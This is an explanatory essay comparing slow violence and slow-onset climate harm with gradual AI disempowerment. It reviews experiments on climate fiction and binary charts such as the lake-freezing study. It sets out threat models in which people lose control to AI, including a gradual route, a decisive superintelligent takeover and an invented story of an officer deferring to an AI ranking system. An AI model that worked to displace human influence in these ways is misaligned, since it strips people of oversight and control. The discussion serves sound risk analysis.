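# Slow violence and slow-onset climate harm as precedents for communicating gradual AI disempowerment

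## Slow violence, slow-onset harm and gradual AI disempowerment

Slow violence is harm that builds up gradually, spreads across places and generations, and often becomes visible only long after its causes. The literary scholar Rob Nixon introduced the term in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), mainly to describe environmental damage such as climate change, deforestation, toxic waste, and the residues that wars leave in soil and bodies. Climate negotiators use a narrower term, slow-onset events, for changes such as sea level rise. Since 2025, some AI researchers have warned of a similar danger, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments as AI takes over the work people do in them, without any machine seizing power.

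People who warn of such harms struggle to be heard because news media and governments respond most readily to sudden, visible events. The title of CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026) suggests that gradual disempowerment was still little known in October 2026, though one researcher quoted in the article called it "a civilization-scale problem".

### Violence without an event

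Nixon defines slow violence as "a violence of delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space", and adds that people typically do not regard it as violence. The Vietnam War is one of his clearest examples. A 2003 *New York Times* editorial said that the United States had killed, or helped to kill, at least 1.5 million people during its dozen years there. That count covers only the war years. Agent Orange, the defoliant that US forces sprayed, left dioxins that collect in the fat of ducks and fish and pass to whoever eats them, and some of the people who became sick were born decades after the fighting ended. Nixon cites a 2002 study that found dioxin levels in the blood of people in Bien Hoa 135 times as high as in Hanoi, which is far north of the sprayed areas.

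Nixon argues that this creates two political problems. First, nobody counts the casualties, which makes it harder to pass laws that would prevent the harm or compensate for it. Second, the benefits of prevention arrive after the politicians who approved it have left office, so governments on two- or four-year cycles treat environmental action as "critical yet not urgent" and postpone it.

The idea has a precursor in peace research. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, the sociologist Johan Galtung (1969) defined violence broadly enough to cover avoidable suffering that no one inflicts directly. He counted as violence whatever keeps people's actual physical and mental condition below what it could be. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century may have been unavoidable, and so not violence, but the same death today is violence because the world now has the medicine to prevent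 it. Galtung then distinguished personal violence, which somebody commits, from structural violence, which has no such actor and appears as unequal power and unequal chances in life. In his example, one husband beating his wife is personal violence, while a million husbands keeping a million wives in ignorance is structural violence.

Nixon shares Galtung's concern with hidden harm but finds his theory too static. Galtung called structural violence "essentially static", comparing it to still water on which personal violence makes the waves, and expected its level to stay fairly stable. Nixon wanted a word for damage that grows and whose connection to its cause weakens over time. The two ideas overlap. A health system that gives the poor worse care year after year is structural violence, and if the neglect slowly wears down a population's health, it is also slow violence. But it is hard to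 describe dioxin moving through a food chain for forty years in Galtung's terms without losing its most important feature, the length of time involved.

At Cancún in 2010, the parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) agreed to work on the loss and damage that climate change causes through both extreme weather and "slow onset events". A footnote to their decision names eight slow onset events: sea level rise, rising temperatures, ocean acidification, glacial retreat and its related effects, salinization, land and forest degradation, biodiversity loss, and desertification.

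The UNFCCC secretariat's technical paper *Slow onset events* (2012) distinguishes rapid-onset events, which are discrete and last days or even hours, from slow-onset events, which develop from small changes over many years or from recurring events that become more frequent or more intense. Drought is missing from the Cancún list, and the secretariat classed it as extreme weather, though closely linked to slow change. Slow-onset harm in the ordinary sense, damage that builds over years, includes drought. The word "event" also fits badly, and a briefing paper for a UNFCCC expert meeting preferred "processes", "hazards" or "impacts".

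Satellites measured an average sea level rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2009, too little for anyone standing on a beach to see. Slow causes can still have sudden effects. The secretariat describes a study in Florida where, once the sea had reached a critical level, a single storm surge turned upland forest and freshwater wetland into mangroves. One of the secretariat's main findings in 2012 was that decision-makers needed better communication about slow-onset events.

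### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why ordinary institutions serve human interests as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger part, the paper argues, is that economies, cultures and states cannot run without people, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

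In the economy, firms need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend those wages, so firms make what people want. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive work more cheaply would break this loop by removing much of firms' need for workers. Firms that kept humans in charge would fall behind firms that did not. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps on investment income or state payments, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In the simple model Kulveit and colleagues use to illustrate the transition, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is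 complete, which could make it harder to sound an alarm.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to hold them, so a belief that ruined a community tended to disappear with that community. AI systems that write, recommend and eventually consume culture could sustain harmful ideas without that limit. Human culture might even flourish in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and traditions now circulate more widely than before, though their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

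States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse orders. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence pushed rulers towards public education and wider political rights. Their best evidence that the dependence matters comes from "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income, tax their citizens little and can ignore them more easily. This evidence is an analogy and does not establish that tax revenue from AI companies would have the same effect. But automation by AI would reduce this dependence further than oil revenue does, since an oil state still needs human police and clerks. A government with automated security forces and administration could keep holding elections that had very little effect.

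These pressures also reinforce one another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. Living standards hold up, but people now rely on a state that no longer needs them. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies want profits, governments want an edge over rivals, individuals want convenience, and those who hold back fall behind. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such accounts leave out resistance and conflict.

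*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary delegation to machines from disempowerment by whether people can still change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. This could happen even if they kept formal authority and remained numerous and materially comfortable.

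A year before Kulveit and colleagues, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two routes to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). On the decisive route, an abrupt and very large event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. On the accumulative route, many smaller AI harms add up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually but not in total. Her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, combines AI-made propaganda, hacked household devices, mass surveillance, eroded rights and an economy in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

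Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) conflates them by defining gradual loss of control as a build-up that ends in a critical event, then illustrating it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment. The difference matters for communication because accumulative risk, as Kasirzadeh describes it, includes a dramatic moment, even if it comes too late to serve as a warning, while the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never have one.

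### Four features that make these harms hard to communicate

Toxic residues, rising seas and a gradual loss of human influence to AI are very different, but they can be compared on four features: a slow pace, wide dispersal, a delay between cause and effect, and the lack of a single responsible actor. The AI case clearly shares the dispersal and delay, but its pace and who would be responsible for it are disputed.

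Gradual disempowerment most clearly resembles slow violence in being dispersed. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe runs through hiring decisions, recommendation systems, tax codes and police forces in many countries at once, none of which looks like a catastrophe on its own. Unlike the damage in Nixon's cases, which falls mainly on poor people far from those who cause it, gradual disempowerment would reach almost everyone, including the people best placed to publicise it.

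The argument also involves delay, because AI adoption brings benefits early, such as cheaper services, growth and perhaps higher wages, while the loss of leverage comes later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same problem in armed forces, where human control may shrink so subtly that no one notices until authority has already gone. This delay is awkward for those who raise the alarm. Unlike Agent Orange, which has identifiable victims, gradual disempowerment is for now largely a forecast, and *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges disagreement over how serious it is. Direct evidence is only starting to appear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found users who appeared to follow AI-written scripts word for word in personal decisions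 that depended on their values. That finding concerns individuals' control over their own beliefs and choices, which is very different from a whole society losing influence over its institutions.

The speed of the process is much less certain. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that "gradual" is relative to a sudden takeover and may mean only a few years. The time axis on Kasirzadeh's chart of her two routes has no units. A five-year shift would be slow compared with a coup but extremely fast compared with sea level rise, and most adults living through it would remember how things were before. Lessons from harms that outlast human memory might then apply only weakly.

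Kulveit and colleagues say that ordinary incentives are enough to cause gradual disempowerment, without anyone scheming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that a few dominant countries and a few leading AI companies hold most of the control. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the dozens of people in charge would have little reason to compete so hard that they disempowered themselves as well. On this view, power is more likely to be concentrated in a small group, and a journalist could name the people who benefited. Nixon's examples of slow violence include harms with identifiable perpetrators. American forces sprayed Agent Orange, and American officials ran 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, but the passage of time made those responsible easy to forget. Only Galtung's structural violence lacks a perpetrator by definition. AI disempowerment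 could therefore have identifiable perpetrators and still be hard to communicate, but the message would be closer to an accusation than to a warning about drift.

Much of the evidence on how to present slow harms comes from experiments that show different groups different versions of a message. Researchers often report the results as an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.2, the two groups' scores still overlap almost completely.

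There are five main views on how to communicate slow harm and whether the lessons from climate change apply to AI. Nixon and those who follow him believe that slow harm needs stories and symbols to give it a shape. Others would present gradual change as thresholds crossed and things lost, such as a lake that no longer freezes in winter. A third group would illustrate distant harm with damage that particular people are suffering now. More sceptical writers hold that making a harm visible is not enough, because the public can understand it and still lack the power or the will to stop it. Finally, some doubt that climate change is a good model for AI and think that even its best-tested lessons might mislead.

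## The view that slow harm needs stories and symbols

Nixon's response to slow violence is literary. He thinks gradual harms get less attention than other disasters partly because they are hard to picture and retell, and that writers can help change this.

He first argues that burning towers, avalanches and tsunamis hold a media audience in a way that toxic build-up cannot, because slow disasters are anonymous and "star nobody". He believes the attacks of 11 September 2001 made this worse in the United States because the collapsing towers fixed the public's idea of what a violent threat looks like. In his judgment, this set efforts to rally people against climate change back by years, though he does not measure the setback.

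Politicians have little reason to correct the imbalance, since the benefits of prevention come too late to help them. A tax rebate that arrives next August is much easier to campaign on. Governments therefore treat environmental measures as "last in, first out," adopting them when money is plentiful and dropping them when it is short. In an interview with Social Text (2011), Nixon added that the neglect can also be deliberate. Those who dump toxic waste or fire depleted-uranium weapons know that the deaths will come late and far away, and they can plan on those deaths being forgotten. He later told the literary website Chapter 16 that time can become "a kind of camouflage" for damage to vulnerable people.

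Nixon concludes that writers need to give these formless threats iconic symbols, so that people can recognise the harm at a glance, and stories that make those symbols dramatic and urgent, so that people care what happens next. He plays on the word "apprehension", which can mean perceiving, dreading or arresting something, and argues that people must be able to perceive a threat before they can arrest it.

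Nixon has "writer-activists" in mind for this work. Some of them started movements, as Ken Saro-Wiwa did in Nigeria and Wangari Maathai did in Kenya. Others used their fame to support an existing campaign, as Arundhati Roy did when she wrote against a large dam on India's Narmada River. Much of their work is non-fiction, which Nixon values for the information it can carry and for its "aura of the real". They also act as go-betweens for poor communities whose own testimony the media tend to discount.

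Novelists can also help people who want to delay action. In the afterword to his thriller *State of Fear* (2004), Michael Crichton calls for twenty more years of data-gathering before any decision on climate policy. The National Academy of Sciences had already told President George W. Bush that humans were warming the planet, but as Rob Nixon recounts, Bush met Crichton privately and called him "an expert scientist".

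### How writers have given slow harm a shape

The marine biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962 to warn Americans about DDT and other pesticides. The chemicals drifted, became more concentrated as they moved up the food chain, and did their damage long after spraying. Carson called this "death by indirection". She described the threat as a shadow, "no less ominous because it is formless and obscure", and tied it to things in her readers' homes. In Nixon's account, she moved some of the country's Cold War anxiety from the Red Peril to the aerosol can on the kitchen shelf. She also attacked the industry's vocabulary, insisting that insecticides and herbicides were "biocides" because they killed far more than pests.

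Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is the best historical evidence for Nixon's view. In an interview for Mongabay India's *How hope and fear in climate fiction impact climate action intentions* (2025), Jayanthi Krishnamachary, a researcher in environmental literature, credits the book with sparking an environmental movement, and Nixon credits Carson with influencing legislation. But one famous success is little evidence of how often such books work, since few people remember the ones that changed nothing. Carson's problem was also easier in one respect, because pesticides are products with names and manufacturers, and a government can ban them.

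A smaller technique is to change what a word suggests. "Glacial" was long a dead metaphor for slowness. Now that glaciers are shrinking, some writers have tried to make it suggest alarming speed, and Nixon groups this with phrases such as "rapid climate change". He cites no evidence that the new meaning has caught on. People who warn of gradual disempowerment have made it harder to convey urgency by putting a word for slowness in the name.

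Nixon also objects to how histories of war choose their end dates. In the *New York Times* editorial on Vietnam, he singles out the phrase "during our dozen years there". He writes that hundreds of thousands of people survived the official war years but later died from Agent Orange. An Institute of Medicine committee has linked the defoliant to seventeen medical conditions, and in 2009 it was still finding new evidence on Parkinson's disease and heart disease. A writer can make this harm visible without inventing anything, by moving the war's end date to include these later deaths.

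Fiction can show those extra years through one character's body. Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People* (2007) is set in Khaufpur, a fictional city based on Bhopal, India, where gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in December 1984. The narrator was a newborn that night. The poison later bent his spine so badly that he walks on all fours, and he calls himself Animal. Almost twenty years later, the survivors are still trying to bring the American company to court.

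Nixon reads the book as an "environmental picaresque", a modern version of the old Spanish form in which a poor outcast lives by his wits and tells his own tale. The form suits slow violence because it moves from episode to episode without needing a neat resolution. Animal's spine also gives the book a symbol that needs no explanation, and Sinha was writing in support of an existing movement. Still, Bhopal is an awkward example of slow violence because it began with a night of mass death that made news around the world. Sinha had to keep readers' attention on the aftermath, but he didn't have to persuade them that something had happened.

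Real people can become symbols as well. Nigeria's military government executed Saro-Wiwa in 1995 after his campaign against Shell. Ten years later, activists fighting a Shell project in County Mayo, Ireland, unveiled a huge mural of him with one of his poems in Gaelic. His story spread partly because it had a martyr and a company that campaigners in both countries could name.

One of the most popular ways to dramatise the future is to ask people what kind of world they want their grandchildren to inherit. Nixon accepts that this has strong emotional appeal, but told Social Text that it frames the problem as a family matter and hides the fact that somebody else's grandchildren, in a distant country, may inherit the damage. It also makes it easy to dismiss people without children, as a US Secretary of Agriculture once did in asking of Carson, "Why is a spinster with no children so concerned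 about genetics?"

### What experiments on climate fiction have found

Critics and novelists often assert that stories will help solve climate change. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a scholar of environmental literature, pointed out in Literary Hub's *On the false promise of climate fiction* that this is "an empirical claim", and set out to test it.

Schneider-Mayerson (2018) began by surveying 161 readers of 19 works of climate fiction in *The Influence of Climate Fiction*. Many said the books had helped them imagine the future, but many also came away with intensely negative feelings about climate change. The readers were younger, more liberal and more worried about the climate than non-readers, so the books mostly reached people who already agreed with their message. Even a strong response could lead to little change in behavior. A teacher in Texas said Barbara Kingsolver's novel *Flight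 Behavior* had made her reconsider her values and priorities, but the change she described was switching to recyclable shopping bags.

A survey of this kind cannot separate a book's effect from the traits of the people who choose to read it. Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, therefore ran the first experiment on climate fiction. *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?* (Weber, 2024) reports that they recruited more than 2,000 people across the United States, while a later review puts the sample at 1,671. All participants were in the groups that Yale's climate researchers label "Concerned" and "Cautious", so the sample excluded both the most alarmed Americans and those who dismiss the problem.

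The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three short stories to read. Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter" takes place in a future American Southwest ruined by drought. Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment" is set on a plane, where a climate scientist talks about global warming with a businessman who doubts it, and someone else on board has a heart attack. The control group read a story by David Foster Wallace with no environmental theme.

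Straight after reading, both climate groups were more worried than before, relative to the control group, that warming would harm them and future generations. They also gave the issue a higher priority and expected more droughts, poverty and refugees. Schneider-Mayerson describes the effects as small to medium in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction* attributes them partly to readers feeling absorbed in the story, which psychologists call transportation, and sometimes identifying with its characters. When the researchers questioned the same people again a month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant.

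Bacigalupi showed readers a catastrophe and Simpson showed them comfortable people avoiding a subject, but the two stories had much the same effects. For anyone writing about slow harm, that similarity matters as much as how those effects faded. A writer may not need to invent a dramatic collapse, at least for readers who already know what the danger is.

Schneider-Mayerson regards the result as a lower limit because one short story is a very small dose. In ordinary life, he argues, people read whole novels and meet the same theme again in films, songs and the news. Other research suggests that the effects of repeated messages last longer. This is a plausible prediction, but it depends on the repetition actually happening. Rice University's *Study finds climate change missing from stories shaping modern culture* describes a study he carried out with others, which found that over 90% of the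 short stories in *The New Yorker* over the past decade did not engage meaningfully with climate change or any other major environmental problem.

Later experiments used different stories and measures, with mixed results. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024) reports a test on 1,085 British adults. Some read a short story about George, who chooses a vegan lunch and signs a petition for his employer to aim for net-zero emissions. Others read a scientific text of similar length, or a control story about George's day that left out the environment. On a seven-point scale of support for climate policies, readers of the climate story averaged 4.45, the same as readers of the control story. Readers of the scientific text averaged 4.78, a small advantage (d = 0.21).

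An animated version of George's day did slightly better. Its viewers offered environmental charities an average of 47 pence out of a pound, against 39 pence in the control group, though they were no more supportive of climate policy. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* also reviews earlier work, which had similarly mixed results. In one American experiment with 158 people, a story about a woman reducing her waste led to more recycling and donations than plain information did. In another, with 438 people, stories about Arctic animals and about Santa Claus and his reindeer did no better than scientific facts and seemed to reduce people's intentions to cut emissions. These results are at most weak evidence against Nixon. George's day is pleasant and nothing goes wrong in it, so it tests whether readers copy a good example, while Nixon is concerned with making damage visible.

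Researchers have also disagreed about how frightening a story should be. In *The role of hope and fear in the impact of climate fiction*, Malecki, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2024) expected fiction that mixed hope and fear to do the most to make people intend to act. They tested this on 2,268 people in India and the United States, using Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, and the prediction failed. Among the Americans, purely frightening fiction raised intentions more than the mixture did. In India, the mixture raised intentions only indirectly, through the hope and fear it aroused. At least for intentions, the American result fits poorly with what one of the researchers, Jagadish Thaker, told Mongabay India, that fear is "good for attention, not for action".

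Frightening fiction can have other unintended effects. Schneider-Mayerson surveyed readers of Bacigalupi's novel *The Water Knife*, a thriller in which American states close their borders and fight over water. Some readers took it as a warning about injustice, but just as many felt grateful for their own comfortable lives. Bacigalupi had meant readers to sympathise with climate migrants, but a cashier in Pennsylvania who described himself as "very liberal" wrote that he was frightened by what people without clean water would do to him to get his.

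A story about political action had much larger effects on what people believed. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, studied about 6,000 Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change but did not know that the government had recently made progress on it. Some watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the large climate law that Congress passed in 2022. Half of this group then watched a five-minute animation about Annie, a young woman whose dog dies in a heatwave. She helps an elderly man organise a march, thousands of people come, and the government finally passes a climate bill.

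The facts about the law raised people's belief that government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations. Annie's story raised it by a further 0.5. It also increased donations to climate lobbying groups by 19% and made viewers 54% more likely to look for information about marches, although it had no detectable effect on emails to Congress. The effects were still strong when Page and colleagues questioned people again one to four days later, in a survey that appeared to come from another researcher. But these viewers already believed in the harm. The animation mainly gave them confidence that protest works, by showing a death, an unresponsive government and a victory within five minutes.

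### What remains untested

These experiments don't quite test Nixon's claim. His examples are mostly long works whose authors spent years alongside a political movement, whereas participants in the experiments read or watched something in a single sitting. The evidence on whole novels comes from surveys of people who chose to read them. The experiments' follow-up periods are also short. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact*, a trial with 1,014 participants, stopped measuring seven to ten days after they watched one climate-themed episode of the television drama *Madam Secretary*.

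*Empirical Ecocriticism* (Schneider-Mayerson, Weik von Mossner and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that researchers have rarely examined slow violence itself. One exception in the book is Nicolai Skiveren's interview study of Danish viewers of *Plastic China*, a 2016 documentary about the plastic recycling industry. Interviews can show how people make sense of a film and where they stop following it, but they cannot measure how far it changes them. In another chapter, Jessica Gall Myrick and Mary Beth Oliver found that readers felt more compassion and less pity when news stories gave victims of pollution more of a direct voice. Compassion, unlike pity, was associated with support for regulating water quality. This finding gives some support for letting a witness speak in the first person, as Sinha does with Animal.

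A book may also matter without changing the average reader. *Silent Spring* could have had much of its effect through a few officials, journalists and organisers, which an experiment that averages the answers of a thousand people would not detect. Nixon's claim could therefore be true despite the disappointing results, but this also makes it harder to test.

### A story about losing influence to AI

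A writer who took this approach to gradual disempowerment would follow one named person in one workplace or family for years. Suppose the witness is Ruth, a housing officer who decides which families get a council flat. In the first year, an AI system drafts her letters. By the third, it ranks the applicants, and she changes the order whenever she has information the system lacks. By the sixth, she has to justify each change in writing, and her manager, who has targets to meet, asks her to make fewer changes. By the tenth, she approves the list every morning without reading it. When a councillor asks why one family has waited so long, nobody in the building knows, and nobody is sure who could change the rules.

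Nobody in this story is obviously to blame. Carson could blame the pesticide manufacturers, Sinha could blame a thinly disguised Union Carbide, and Saro-Wiwa could blame Shell. Ruth's manager wants to clear a backlog, the software company wants to sell a product that works, and the applicants want quicker decisions. Adding a scheming machine would turn the novel into a story about AI takeover, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without a takeover. A powerful executive would be easier to justify as the villain if control over AI ends up with a few companies and governments, as some critics of Kulveit and colleagues expect.

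Ruth may also be content. Her hours are shorter, fewer applicants shout at her, and the waiting list moves faster. Readers can see from Animal's spine that something terrible has happened to him, but Ruth has no visible injury. The process that helped the climate stories persuade people could even work in reverse here, because readers who identify with Ruth may share her contentment and decide they would like her job.

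One solution is irony, which lets readers notice what Ruth does not. Simpson's story about comfortable people on a plane suggests that a quiet story can work as well as one set in a ruined desert. But Simpson's readers already knew about climate change and were at least somewhat worried about it. Gradual disempowerment is far less familiar, and someone who had never heard of it might read about ten years of Ruth's life and see only a successful modernisation.

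The other solution is non-fiction. A journalist could choose a real housing office now, record who makes which decisions, and go back every year to see what has changed. Readers would not have to trust a novelist's forecast, and the housing officers could describe the change in their own words. But the officers might keep their authority, in which case there would be no slow harm to report.

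## The view that gradual change should be shown as thresholds and losses

Communicators can also make a slow harm visible without telling a story by using binary presentation, which shows a gradual trend as a series of yes-or-no outcomes. A town's average winter temperature may rise so slowly that a graph of it looks unremarkable. But the same warming may determine whether the local lake freezes, and people notice when they can no longer skate.

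### An experiment with a frozen lake

The best-known test of this idea began when Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton University, looked for effects of climate change in Princeton, New Jersey, which rarely suffers dramatic floods, fires or droughts. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, she and her co-authors describe how she searched old local newspapers and talked to long-term residents. She learned that skating on Lake Carnegie had declined sharply over the past century, and that people missed it. The team had also been reading about shifting baselines, the tendency to judge the present against recent experience, and wondered if a record of whether the lake froze each winter might counteract it.

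Liu, Jake Snell, Thomas Griffiths and Rachit Dubey tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They told participants about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a holiday tradition of skating on the lake. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a graph of the town's mean winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while the rest saw a chart showing whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated both datasets with matched correlations so that the trend would be equally strong in each. All participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town.

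People who saw the lake chart perceived a larger impact than people who saw the temperature chart. Among 799 participants, the effect was between small and medium (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the lake group would give a higher rating than a random member of the temperature group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the charts made no difference. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, a summary for science communicators, reports average ratings of 7.5 out of 10 for the lake group and 6.6 for the temperature group, though it gives a slightly smaller sample of 766. The lake group also thought the town's temperature had risen more, even though the other group had seen the actual temperatures.

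The team found the same effect when it replaced the invented town with real records from five Northern Hemisphere lakes at risk of losing their ice. According to SciCommBites, 235 people took part, and the averages were 7.8 for the lake charts and 6.7 for the temperature graphs.

To find the reason, the researchers asked 398 people in a follow-up study whether they could see a point at which the pattern changed, and in which year the biggest shift occurred. Of those who saw the lake chart, 73% reported such a point, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more closely on when it happened. But the underlying change was gradual, and Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an "illusion".

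In both groups, people who saw a sudden shift also rated the impact of climate change higher. This fits the team's explanation but does not prove it, since people who already think the impact is large may be quicker to see a shift. The two charts also differed in both subject and form. People can feel the loss of ice on a skating lake in a way they can't with a mean temperature, and the researchers accept that emotional connection may have contributed. Comparing a chart of the number of frozen days each winter with one that shows only whether the lake froze would separate the two explanations better, because both charts would be about ice.

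The main result of *Informing the Boiling Frog* concerns perceived impact, and the paper leaves to future research whether such charts can lead people to act. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* gives reason for caution. In this large American experiment comparing many messages, six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

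The finding also rests on one team's work. Dubey's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home* reports more than 2,000 participants in total, and the team found the effect each time it tested for it, but no other group appears to have published a replication.

### How steady warming can look like a sudden break

To see where the illusion comes from, suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's mean temperature is below −2 °C. Winters vary around the long-run average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C. That average rises by a twentieth of a degree a year, from −4 °C to 0 °C over eighty years.

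The chance of freezing is the share of the bell curve below −2 °C. This equals Φ((−2 − μ)/2), where μ is the long-run average in a given year and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. At the start, −2 °C is one standard deviation above the average, so the lake freezes in 84% of winters. Halfway through, the average has reached −2 °C and the chance is 50%. By the end it is 16%. On average, the lake freezes in about 15 of the first 20 winters, 12 of the next 20, then 8, then 5.

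The ice-free winters will not look evenly spaced on a chart, even though nothing abrupt has happened. In the first twenty years, the chance that any particular stretch of five winters is entirely ice-free is no more than about two in a thousand. Over the last twenty years, that chance rises from about one in five to about two in five. Somebody who lives through such a run may well remember it as the time the lake stopped freezing. A different random sequence of winters in the same climate would put the apparent turning point in a different year.

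This may be why viewers of Liu's lake chart agreed so closely on the date of the shift. They all saw the same chance cluster of winters, so their agreement is not evidence that the climate changed that year.

The lake chart also contains less information than the temperature graph, since winters at −2.1 °C and −8 °C both count as frozen. In the invented example, the year has a correlation of 0.50 with temperature but only about 0.42 with whether the lake froze. People in the experiment still perceived more change from the lake chart.

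The same arithmetic raises a doubt about whether the Townsville charts were equivalent. If the researchers matched each record's correlation with time, the lake data implied slightly faster warming than the temperature data, because a lake record derived from the same winters would have had a weaker correlation. The difference is probably too small to explain the whole result, and this objection applies less to the experiment with real lakes.

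### Warming stripes and the ozone hole

The most famous chart similar to the lake chart is the "warming stripes", which Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, published in 2018. Each year since 1850 has one vertical stripe, blue if the world was cooler than its average for 1961–2010 and red if it was warmer. Darker shades mark larger differences. The basic version has no dates, numbers or labels, and campaigners have put it on mugs, sports kit and public buildings.

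Dubey thinks the stripes work in a similar way, although their varying shades mean they aren't strictly binary, because people see a block of blue giving way to a block of red. He also points to a graphic in *The Economist* that reduces the decline of Arctic sea ice to three snapshots, from 1980, 2000 and 2019, and to charts that show whether Toronto or Berlin had a white Christmas each year. The Christmas charts are most like the lake example because they record the loss of something people cared about.

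The popularity of the stripes is poor evidence that they change minds. Dawson, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Stripes*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on them. In the first experiment, 315 British adults answered questions about climate change while looking at the blue and red stripes, a yellow and purple version, or no graph. The stripes made no significant difference to how risky people thought climate change was, how they felt about it, or how much public money they would spend on it.

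The stripes also did not teach people how much the world had warmed. The average guess across the three groups was 6.8 °C, when the true figure is about 1.1 °C. Among people who had never seen the stripes before the study, those shown them guessed 7.5 °C and those not shown them guessed 5.9 °C, so the graph seems to have made first-time viewers' guesses less accurate. In a second experiment, also with 315 people, Dawson and colleagues tested a version with dates, temperatures and bars of different heights. Just over half of its viewers gave a roughly correct figure, compared with about a quarter of those who saw the plain stripes, but the new version did not make people more worried or more willing to act.

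Dawson and colleagues also report that people who saw stripes in the first experiment were less willing than people who saw no graph to cut their travel, energy use and shopping or to vote for climate policies. They averaged 5.67 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 6.23 for those who saw no graph. This is weak evidence that the stripes backfired, because the analysis was exploratory, the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of significance on a two-sided test, and most of it comes from the yellow and purple stripes, which hardly anybody uses.

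The lake chart changed people's answers and the stripes did not, probably in part because participants knew only what the researchers told them about Townsville, so a single chart could strongly influence their judgement. Most adults already have an opinion on global warming, and looking at the stripes for twenty seconds is unlikely to change it. Another likely reason is that the stripes show a sharp contrast but not what anyone has lost. The studies also made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared two graphs, while Dawson's first experiment compared a graph with no graph.

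The ozone "hole" is an older and more successful example. It is an area over Antarctica where the ozone layer becomes much thinner each spring, not a literal hole. Scientists draw its edge where the amount of ozone overhead falls below 220 Dobson units. The hole is therefore a kind of binary presentation, because it uses a continuous quantity to classify places as inside or outside.

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000) asked why the public understood and worried about the ozone hole while climate change remained in "a public limbo". He assumed that most people have little reason to learn science and do so only when something makes it easy and relevant. The ozone threat came with what he calls bridging metaphors, simple images from popular culture that help people grasp a technical idea. Here the image was a damaged shield that lets in dangerous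 rays, which is familiar from science fiction. The hole also created a "hot crisis", meaning a sense of immediate and concrete risk that affected everyday life. Ungar thought climate change lacked both the metaphors and the sense of crisis.

Ungar's comparison is persuasive about what the public understood, but it involves only two cases, and they differ in many other ways. A few companies made most of the chemicals that destroy ozone, and they could develop substitutes, whereas most of the world economy runs on fossil fuels. A better metaphor for climate change would not have removed that dependence, so we can infer little from the success of ozone policy about how much the word "hole" helped.

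### The dispute over "tipping points"

The turning point in the invented lake example exists only in the viewer's perception, but some natural systems may have real ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, defines a tipping point as a critical threshold "beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". For example, the Amazon rainforest might dry out until much of it became grassland and could not easily recover.

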